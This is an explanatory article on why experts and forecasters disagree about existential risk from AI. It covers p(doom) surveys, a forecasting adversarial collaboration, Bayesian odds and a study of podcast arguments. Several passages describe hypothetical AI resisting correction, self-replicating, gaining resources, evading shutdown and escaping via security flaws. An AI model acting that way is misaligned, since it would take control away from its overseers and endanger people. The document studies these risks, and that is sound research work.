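# Psychological and social explanations of disagreement about existential risk from AI

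## What do people disagree about, and what would explain it?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers. The usual argument for taking it seriously is that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at nearly everything, but nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system pursues the goals its makers intended. According to this argument, a system with other goals may, if it is capable enough, successfully resist people's attempts to correct it. People who reject the argument reply that such systems are a long way off, that AI will stay a tool with no aims of its own, or that operators can always switch it off.

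Researchers often summarise their view as p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Their estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) illustrates the extremes with two well-known computer scientists: Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and puts it at effectively zero. Many others fall in between. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gives extinction at least a 10% chance, according to The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance at about half and compares it to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.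 Those who put the risk high are the concerned, and those who put it low are the sceptics, though any percentage chosen to divide them would be arbitrary.

The most discussed estimate of 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to keep AI systems acting as humans intend) at the AI company Anthropic. In September, he wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was backing a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned in protest. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that the figure was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's. He also called the risk from today's models low. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, then told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate. He said in the same interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted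 in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

People with striking estimates are more likely to make the news, so surveys are a better guide to the middle of the field. The newest large one is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. Its main question on the subject was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results. A year earlier the median had been 5%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A quarter of the answers were at 1% or below, as Hanania notes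 in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

These figures have known weaknesses. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about one in ten people replied. The sample probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies because, according to Portfolio, those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, which is a long time in this field.

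A second source is the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts alongside superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term predictions. It surveyed them between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the questions. None of those it describes concerns extinction. The closest is about a catastrophe due to AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put that at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, and the median superforecaster at 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. (Those overall medians come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.)

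### Different questions behind one number

Put side by side, these estimates turn out to answer different questions.

| Who answered | Outcome | Time span | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | the next decade | over 10% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none stated | median 10% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | by 2100 | median 5% |
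| Superforecasters, May–June 2026 | the same | by 2100 | median 2.4% |

Some of the spread in p(doom) therefore arises because people are answering different questions. Suppose Anna says 2% and Ben says 30%. When asked more specific questions, both put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct at 2% in the next ten years and 10% by 2100. Both also put the chance that AI either drives humanity extinct or permanently takes control from it at 20% by 2100 and 30% over the next thousand years. Anna had originally answered the first of these questions and Ben the last. Each estimate must be at least as high as the one before, because it covers the same possibilities and more.

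In practice, people often switch between such questions. Coxon spoke of AI killing everyone "by the end of the decade", while Hubinger spoke of the next ten years. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's 10% as a figure for "this decade", which shortens his time span by about six years.

People also differ on which outcome they are estimating. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline is about extinction, but Christiano was describing loss of control, which might lead to extinction or might leave humanity alive for a very long time without running its own affairs. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we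 need social singularity?*, separates older scenarios, in which AI systems rapidly seize control, from newer ones, in which people gradually hand over the economy, culture and politics until they cannot get them back. Someone who finds the first kind absurd may find the second quite likely, so their p(doom) could be 1% or 40% depending on what they count as doom.

Conditional claims are also hard to compare with p(doom) estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, gives no percentage, according to International Business Times. The title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. A reader could accept the book's argument and still have a p(doom) of 20% if they thought governments would probably stop anyone from building superhuman AI. Some members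 of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a somewhat similar argument, that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before the deaths reached 10% of humanity.

Even small changes to a question affect people's answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording.

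Defining terms would not end the disagreement, and in places would widen it. In the table, Hubinger's "over 10%" and the researchers' median of 10% seem to agree, but his estimate is for a narrower outcome and a much shorter period. Anyone who puts the chance of everyone dying by 2036 above 10% must put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 2050 at least as high. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts that second chance at 2%, so estimates for the same question differ by at least a factor of five.

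People disagree about the risk from AI even when they are asked about the same outcome and date. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the replies. Three professors of mathematics at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group held that too little is known for any estimate. The sample was small and the newspaper chose it, but differences of definition don't explain the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people who disagreed strongly about the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, and had them work on the question together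 in what it called an adversarial collaboration.

### Evidence, minds and groups

The remaining disagreement may arise simply because people have seen different evidence or start from different premises, and reason well from there. The panel's median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still no more than a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Two forecasters who agree entirely about the dangers could therefore give very different estimates of the risk just because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

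Field surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, mostly academics, and found that their opinions fell into two clusters. Those who expected future AI to be a tool without its own goals also tended to think that people can simply switch it off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the other cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought that researchers should worry. Someone who reasons correctly from the premise that AI will be a tool will arrive at a low estimate of existential risk.

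Psychological explanations look for feelings or traits, such as fear, hope, temperament or pride, that shape a person's beliefs where evidence should. The best known is motivated reasoning, in which a person's reasoning is steered partly by what they want to be true or want to be seen to believe. People can do this without feeling dishonest. An engineer who would have to give up a job she loves if the risk were high may read a reassuring paper once, with relief, and an alarming one three times, looking for the flaw. Even if every flaw she finds is real, her reasoning is biased because she didn't search the reassuring paper as carefully.

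Social explanations trace disagreement to people's relationships with others. One such explanation is group identity, the part of a person's sense of self that comes from belonging to a group, such as a profession, a movement or a company. If the group has a settled opinion about AI, its members can lose friends and standing by dropping that opinion, and they may keep it for that reason without noticing. Field sees signs that the argument over AI has "begun to turn tribal", with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults.

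Members of a group may also share a view because of who chose to join, which is easy to mistake for members influencing one another. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience at a 2026 Harvard event answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the difference largely to who chose to attend, along with changes to the question and the more than two years between the surveys.

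In practice the three sorts of explanation are hard to tell apart. Field also found that the least concerned people in his survey were the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. Only 21% of his experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that advanced systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Perhaps the sceptics lack evidence and would worry more if they read more, which is roughly Field's interpretation. Or perhaps they found the basic idea silly and so stopped reading, or never started because their colleagues think it is silly. A single survey of 111 people, about a tenth of those he wrote to, cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

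### Why someone believes it, and whether it is so

Psychological and social explanations of a belief all share a limit, which is that they don't show whether the belief is true. Suppose a man owns a house near a river and is sure that it will never flood. One explanation is that he put his life savings into the house and cannot bear the thought of losing it. Another is that the house stands four metres above the highest flood on record. Both can be true at once, but the first gives only a cause of his belief, while the second gives a reason for it. A buyer who wants to know whether the house will flood should measure the height of the ground, however obvious the owner's feelings are.

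Arguments about AI often confuse why people hold a belief with whether it is true. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), Ball traces the alarm to the AI industry itself. In his account, the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men building machines beyond everyone else's comprehension, so successfully that the men now seem to believe it. Even if he is right about the causes, the machines could still be dangerous. Concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Researchers at the AI companies insist, in interviews that The Standard describes, that their fear is sincere and not marketing. No doubt it is, but sincere fears can be mistaken.

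Both camps offer psychological and social explanations of each other's views, and three charges are common. The first is that people take their view of the risk from their group. The concerned are said to take theirs from a close-knit community that talks mostly to itself, and the sceptics from a profession or industry where worrying about extinction is faintly embarrassing. The second, made only against the concerned, is that some people need a catastrophic view that sets them apart and will find a way to keep it whatever happens. The third is self-interested motivated reasoning. Critics say that the concerned gain attention, funding, or a reputation for building something terrifyingly powerful, and that the sceptics gain salaries, higher share prices and freedom from regulation.

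## Does the disagreement survive long discussion?

The simplest explanation of the disagreement is that one side hasn't heard the other's arguments. The sceptics may never have heard a good case for worry, or the concerned may talk mostly to each other and rarely have to answer a capable critic. If this fully explains the disagreement, the two sides should move closer once they have argued for long enough.

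The Forecasting Research Institute first tested whether the disagreement survives long discussion in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022. Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of several kinds of disaster, worked on the questions together, and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. The gap was widest for AI, but the experts also gave higher figures for extinction from nuclear weapons and biological risks, so part of the disagreement about AI may have little to do with AI itself.

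Experts and superforecasters often agreed about the next few years, and when they differed, the difference was modest. For example, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), AI systems were good enough to win by 2025. The experts' forecast was therefore five years too late and the superforecasters' ten. This is only weak evidence in the experts' favour, because someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it kills anybody.

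Several readers thought the tournament was a poor test. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, which also had to cover a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Another critic had not noticed any participants with substantial expertise in machine learning.

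### Eight weeks of argument

The institute ran its adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, partly to find out whether these critics were right. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree have to show that they can describe each other's views fairly, and then try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

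Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism referred people for the concerned group. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do the most good they can, and many of them worry about AI. The concerned group therefore consisted of good advocates known to one network. Their median estimate at the start was 25%, while the median AI expert in the tournament had given 3% for extinction. The project could test whether people from the two ends of the debate converge, but its results don't show much about AI researchers in general.

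Everyone estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included extinction and any collapse that, for at least a million years, leaves fewer than a million people alive or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics received background reading, including Holden Karnofsky's essay series on why this century may be the most important in history, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's position and look for cruxes. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the reading and discussion, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

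After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end.

Little of even this small convergence came from the discussion. In the individual forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues list, the same participant was the median of the concerned group at the start and the end. This participant went from 25% to 20% because people had reacted to AI risk more seriously in the preceding months than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to respond. Two more of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the policy response, and one of them went from 60% to 30%. No one in the concerned group raised their estimate.

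Discussion moved a few people. One concerned participant dropped from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, which the project didn't count as an existential catastrophe. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and a sixth raised theirs only to correct a typing error. One of the five had misunderstood what counted as a collapse. Another sceptic cut a forecast, then doubled it after noticing that most people's were higher, citing "Wisdom of the crowds". Even so, the sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The project had no comparison group of similar people who didn't take part, so nobody knows how much these forecasts would have changed without it.

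### Had they understood each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues consider four hypotheses. The first is that the groups disagree because they haven't engaged with or understood each other's arguments. To test this, they asked every participant at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to be extinct by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, that theory deserves little weight without real examples, and that people will probably learn to control AI. The concerned group listed nearly the same arguments for the sceptics' side.

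The sceptics summarised the concerned group's views almost as well. They knew that the concerned worry about fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and companies with reasons to cut corners. But their summaries left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go *right* for humanity to survive. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project on the Effective Altruism Forum. The omission may be serious, because much of the disagreement depends on that argument.

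The report's summary calls the evidence against this first hypothesis "moderate", while its conclusion calls it "strong". Moderate seems closer, because a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why others find it persuasive, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic said the same of the concerned. Only the sceptics received the extra reading, so the project was a better test of whether they had missed something than of whether the concerned had.

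Field's least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety research, but his survey left open whether they would worry more if they read more. (The abstract and results table of his paper seem to give different figures for how many had heard of instrumental convergence, but the general pattern doesn't depend on that figure.) The adversarial collaboration helps with this question. It comes closer to an experiment than the survey did, because the sceptics did the reading and stayed sceptical. Unfamiliarity can't explain their low estimates, though it might still explain why some of Field's respondents are unworried.

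People who are new to the arguments seem to change their views. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case for expecting extinction. In a longer conversation afterward, Greg Kestin, a physicist there, put counterarguments to him, and then the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and could match the answers of 89 people. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised it and one lowered it, for an average rise of 3 points. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, eight kept their estimate and two lowered it.

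Prior familiarity had no significant relation to people's estimates before the event, so the newcomers didn't move further just because they had started lower. Most likely, people who already knew the arguments had already taken them into account. But the pattern would be the same if the experts had simply stopped listening. The numbers are also small, and two experts changing their minds could easily be chance. Some people may have felt pressure to report more worry after an hour with a persuasive speaker who had also co-written the study, although the survey was anonymous.

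The Harvard figures also cast doubt on the idea that knowledge brings concern. In Field's survey, people who were more familiar with the subject were more worried. At Harvard, familiarity was unrelated to risk estimates before the event, and afterwards the more familiar participants gave lower estimates. Neither sample is representative, but it would be unwise to assume that a good lecture would alarm sceptics in general. Lack of exposure probably explains some of the disagreement among newcomers, but very little of it among people who have been arguing for months.

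### What would change their minds by 2030?

The second hypothesis is that the two sides expect different things to happen in the near future. If so, their estimates should converge once they know which side was right.

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these questions and about an hour each on four. For every question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

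To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much each participant expected to learn from the answer. Suppose Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would go up to 28% if it did and down to 15.7% if it didn't. These must average out, weighted by their chances, to the 20% she started with. The value of the question to her is

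$$V = 0.35 \times D(0.28,\, 0.20) + 0.65 \times D(0.157,\, 0.20)$$

where $D(p, q) = p \log_{10}\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ measures how far her new estimate $p$ is from her old one $q$. This comes to about 0.0045. A crystal ball that told her for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth about 0.217, so the question gives her roughly 2% of what there is to know. By the standards of this project, that is a good question.

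Many popular topics were useless by this measure. The median person on each side wouldn't change their estimate at all on learning that the US economy was growing by 4% a year, that the government required testing of AI systems before release, or that AI had become a party-political issue. The table shows some questions that did better with at least one group. The median starting estimate is 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the sceptics.

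| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned | Risk if it happens: concerned | Chance of event: sceptics | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Two major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
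| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

The question about a solution to alignment illustrates how little the two sides' cruxes overlap. Both groups put the chance of a solution at 5%. The concerned think one would nearly eliminate the danger, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast, perhaps because the concerned would choose the experts who decide whether the solution works.

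The crux that did most to bring people together was about dangerous capabilities. It asks whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for such capabilities, or a group with similar aims will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the effect on a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake, who puts the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who puts it at 22.9%. If the answer is yes, Yael rises to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, which widens the gap from 22.7 points to about 30. If the answer is no, Yael drops to 19.4% and Blake barely moves, so the gap shrinks to about 19 points. Since both think "no" is likelier, they should expect the gap to shrink by about 5% by 2031.

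The best available crux would thus leave 95% of the disagreement unresolved, and most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group lowering their forecasts if the crux event doesn't happen. This is partly arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will one day put it at 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. One of the most extreme sceptics noticed something similar on a call. This sceptic saw about an even chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and wrote that "maybe that means my forecast is too low". The sceptic raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again, to 0.0001%.

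The wording of the capability crux makes it hard to settle whether it has been met since 2023. An evaluator has to conclude that models have all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation of them. An alarming incident isn't enough unless an evaluator draws that conclusion from it. Evaluators set their own standard for what counts as effective, and if they disagree, a panel has to work out what most of them think. The question stays open until 31 December 2030, and before then people could reasonably disagree about whether the same test results are enough.

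Even an undisputed yes might not resolve much of the disagreement. The median sceptic said that it would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%. But one sceptic, James, objected that models might have the three abilities only in a very weak form, and that people would respond by working harder on safety. The concerned group's median would stay at 25%. Some of them would be reassured, because a yes would mean that testing had caught the problem in time, while others would conclude that dangerous AI was coming sooner.

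People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates when governments began to pay attention. In a quick survey, the median concerned participant said they would put existential risk at 37% if two escalating AI disasters occurred, each killing many people or doing great damage. When they spent an hour thinking about nearly the same question, the median answer was 17%, which was below their original estimate.

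### Waiting for one's own side

The sceptics expected to learn most from the question of whether superforecasters would become worried. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the concerned expected to learn most from whether alignment researchers would become less worried. So both sides said the best reason to change their minds would be that people like them had done so.

Participants had little of this trust in the other side's authorities. The question about alignment researchers was whether at least three of five named people, including Soares and Neel Nanda, would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. The median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6% if so, and raise it to about 32% if not. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. The answer would therefore probably widen the gap between the two sides, more than the answer to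 any other question the project tried. The concerned participants were a little more open than the sceptics to the other side's authorities. They expected to learn something if superforecasters became worried, though much less than they would learn from their own authorities.

The questions were "highly informative" only relative to the others. For the median member of each group, the top-ranked question was only 1% to 2.5% as informative as knowing the outcome for certain. But the ranking isn't just an accident of who took part. When Rosenberg and colleagues randomly resampled their participants, the question about alignment researchers stayed near the top of the concerned group's list almost every time, and the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the sceptics' other questions in about three-quarters of the samples.

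The authors offer two explanations. One is normative influence, in which people follow their peers to keep their approval. The other, which they think is more likely, is informational influence, in which people treat their peers' views as evidence, whether or not they care about approval. On this account, if several people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would have changed yours, even if you don't know what it was. Similarly, you might take an umbrella because everyone coming in from the street has one.

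A comment by Gus, one of the sceptics, fits the second reading. Alignment researchers hadn't convinced him so far, and he didn't see why he should follow them if they changed their minds. Whether he did would "depend on why they are changing their mind". Someone who follows peers for information should lose interest in their opinions once they know the reasons behind them, whereas someone who follows them for approval should still be influenced even when the reasons are bad. The project had no question that separated the two, and that is left for future work.

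Even purely informational influence can keep a disagreement going for a long time. If people on each side treat a change of mind as evidence only when it comes from their own side, the first person on each side to change their mind must do so for some other reason.

### Different dates for the same fears

The third hypothesis is that the groups expect different things in the long run. Both groups think AI will probably become powerful this century. The sceptics' median forecast is a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%.

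The two groups differ about when AI will have displaced humans as the main force that decides the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said never. In later interviews, sceptics explained that the last few percent of tasks might include many of the important ones, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems or find them too expensive.

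Participants also estimated the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10, in each case because of AI. These are the median answers:

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
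| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median.) The concerned put the chance of severe harm from AI over a thousand years at about 40%, and the sceptics put it at about 30%. The concerned think humanity will probably be safe if it gets through this century, while the sceptics think the danger is modest now and will continue for centuries.

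The two sides still disagree, and part of the convergence comes from including outcomes much milder than extinction. The concerned group's median for the chance that AI intentionally wipes out humanity by 2100 is 12%, and the sceptics' is 0.02%. The gap is also wide for catastrophes that could leave survivors. The concerned put the chance that AI kills more than 60% of people within five years at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%. Forecasts for the year 3023 are also barely more than guesses, as many participants said. Still, the figures are evidence against the common view that the sceptics cannot imagine AI going badly wrong, and several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high.

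### Which outcome needs explaining?

The last of the four hypotheses is that the dispute over AI rests on deeper differences in how people think about the future. Both sides accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics find it extraordinary to claim that humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, will be gone by 2100. The concerned see the extraordinary claim as the one that people will go on living safely alongside something much more intelligent, because the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents.

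Teshi, one of the concerned participants, described the result as two styles of reasoning. Sceptics list the things that must all happen for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned do the same for survival. If extinction takes five steps, each with a 25% chance, the risk is about 0.1%. If survival takes five steps, each with a 95% chance, the risk is about 23%. These numbers are invented, but the resulting risks are close to the two groups' actual medians, and neither calculation requires bad reasoning or a very strange belief about any single step.

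Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics were more inclined to rely on how slowly the world has usually changed. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned reason the same way about other subjects. If they trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, it could be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. The project asked participants only about AI, so its results can't resolve the question.

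Another reader thought the difference might come from the positions themselves. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a sceptic can simply point to that record. Anyone who predicts a break with it has to explain why this time will be different, and the explanation will tend to be long, whatever kind of thinker they are. A third reader agreed but said this doesn't help the concerned, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader thought that if such an argument fails to persuade a group of smart people picked for their accuracy, its supporters should take that as a strong warning.

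That last point would be stronger if superforecasters had been accurate about this sort of question. In the forecasting competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question was open for 214 days, and most of the evidence on human forecasting concerns world politics up to two years ahead. There is no evidence that anyone can reliably forecast technology 77 years ahead. Each side's refusal to change its mind is therefore a reason for the other to check its reasoning, but it doesn't show which side is mistaken.

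The project didn't establish why one person starts from the record and another from the argument. The researchers mention training, personality, social incentives and knowledge of AI as possible causes. They noticed that the sceptics tended to meet deadlines and answer emails, which may mean that they are more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned are more open to new experiences, but nobody measured either trait. The researchers also cite work on motivated reasoning as one possible reason why so much discussion produced so little agreement. But people who start from different assumptions and see little new evidence could still disagree without any such motive.

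## Can careful reasoning alone lead people this far apart?

The main rival to the psychological and social explanations is that both sides reason well but start from different premises.

The standard model of careful reasoning is Bayes' rule. A person starts with a prior, the probability they give a claim before taking in a particular piece of evidence. They then ask how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, which is the likelihood ratio. If they write probabilities as odds, the rest is one multiplication:

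$$\text{new odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{old odds}$$

The adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%. As odds, these are 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, which differ by a factor of about 208. To reach the concerned view, the sceptic therefore needs evidence about 208 times more probable if AI will cause an existential catastrophe than if it won't. The median sceptic said that one capability test would raise their estimate tenfold, which implies a ratio of only about ten.

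Suppose both sides accept that ratio of ten and the test comes back positive. The sceptic's estimate rises from 0.12% to 1.2%, and the concerned person's from 20% to 71%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet they are now 70 percentage points apart instead of 20. Their odds still differ by a factor of 208, and evidence that they interpret the same way cannot change that factor. They can agree for practical purposes only if enough evidence accumulates to make both nearly certain.

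### Five ordinary disagreements

A gap of this size doesn't require a very strange opinion about anything. Suppose Maria and Erik both think that an existential catastrophe takes five steps. Companies build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, its goals differ from the ones its makers intended, people give it real power anyway, they fail to correct it in time, and the result is extinction or permanent collapse. Each of them estimates the chance of every step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Maria says 72% each time and Erik says 26%:

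$$0.72^5 \approx 0.19 \qquad\qquad 0.26^5 \approx 0.0012$$

Maria ends up at 19% and Erik at 0.12%, close to the two medians. Maria and Erik multiply the same list of steps, unlike the two sides as Teshi described them, yet their results are just as far apart.

But they have to lean the same way at every step. If Erik were more worried than Maria on two of the five, she would be at 2.5% and he would be at 0.9%, a small disagreement by the standards of this debate. One assumption behind all five steps, such as how well institutions cope with new technology, would explain why Erik is always calmer, and so would a wish to arrive at a low number.

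### What the two sides argue

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the assumptions behind people's public arguments about AI. They drew on nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, in which researchers, executives and writers typically talk for two or three hours. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and broke it down into chains of premises leading to conclusions. A third model compared the results and produced a final version.

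The models also added premises that guests had left unstated. For example, Yampolskiy compares guaranteeing permanent safety to writing the most complex software ever without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. His argument also needs the premise that nobody has ever done this, which he didn't state.

The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same person, and had the models check whether one speaker could hold both. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82%) as incompatible. The figure was 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships, so optimistic and pessimistic guests contradict each other much more often about extinction than about the other two subjects.

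The 82% may be too high, because the researchers designed this step to miss as few conflicts as possible. In one of the pairs, LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. A person could believe both, just as most people believe that the risks of flying are manageable and that nobody can guarantee no plane will ever crash.

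For each conflicting pair, the models then looked for premises that clash. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved a root disagreement. The table gives each premise type's average share of the root disagreements and of all premises in the arguments compared.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
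| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual: present or past | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | 4.0% | 5.5% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts, and only about a ninth are about values. Guests state many facts, but their opponents seldom dispute those facts. Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration also found a dispute mainly about causes and forecasts. Its participants had weeks in which unstated values could emerge.

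LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree on seven points, three of which are fundamental. These are whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether humanity's record of finding countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance. The other four, including whether making a system better also makes it safer, all depend on how gradual progress will be. An assumption like this, shared by several points, could lead a careful person to lean the same way at every step of a long argument.

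The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree partly about what counts as evidence. Andreessen dismisses arguments for extinction as untestable and therefore unscientific, while Yudkowsky describes a specific route by which an AI system could find security flaws and escape. None of the five types fits this dispute well. The models classified it as factual, while the researchers classified some similar disputes as value judgements and accept that such cases may need separate analysis.

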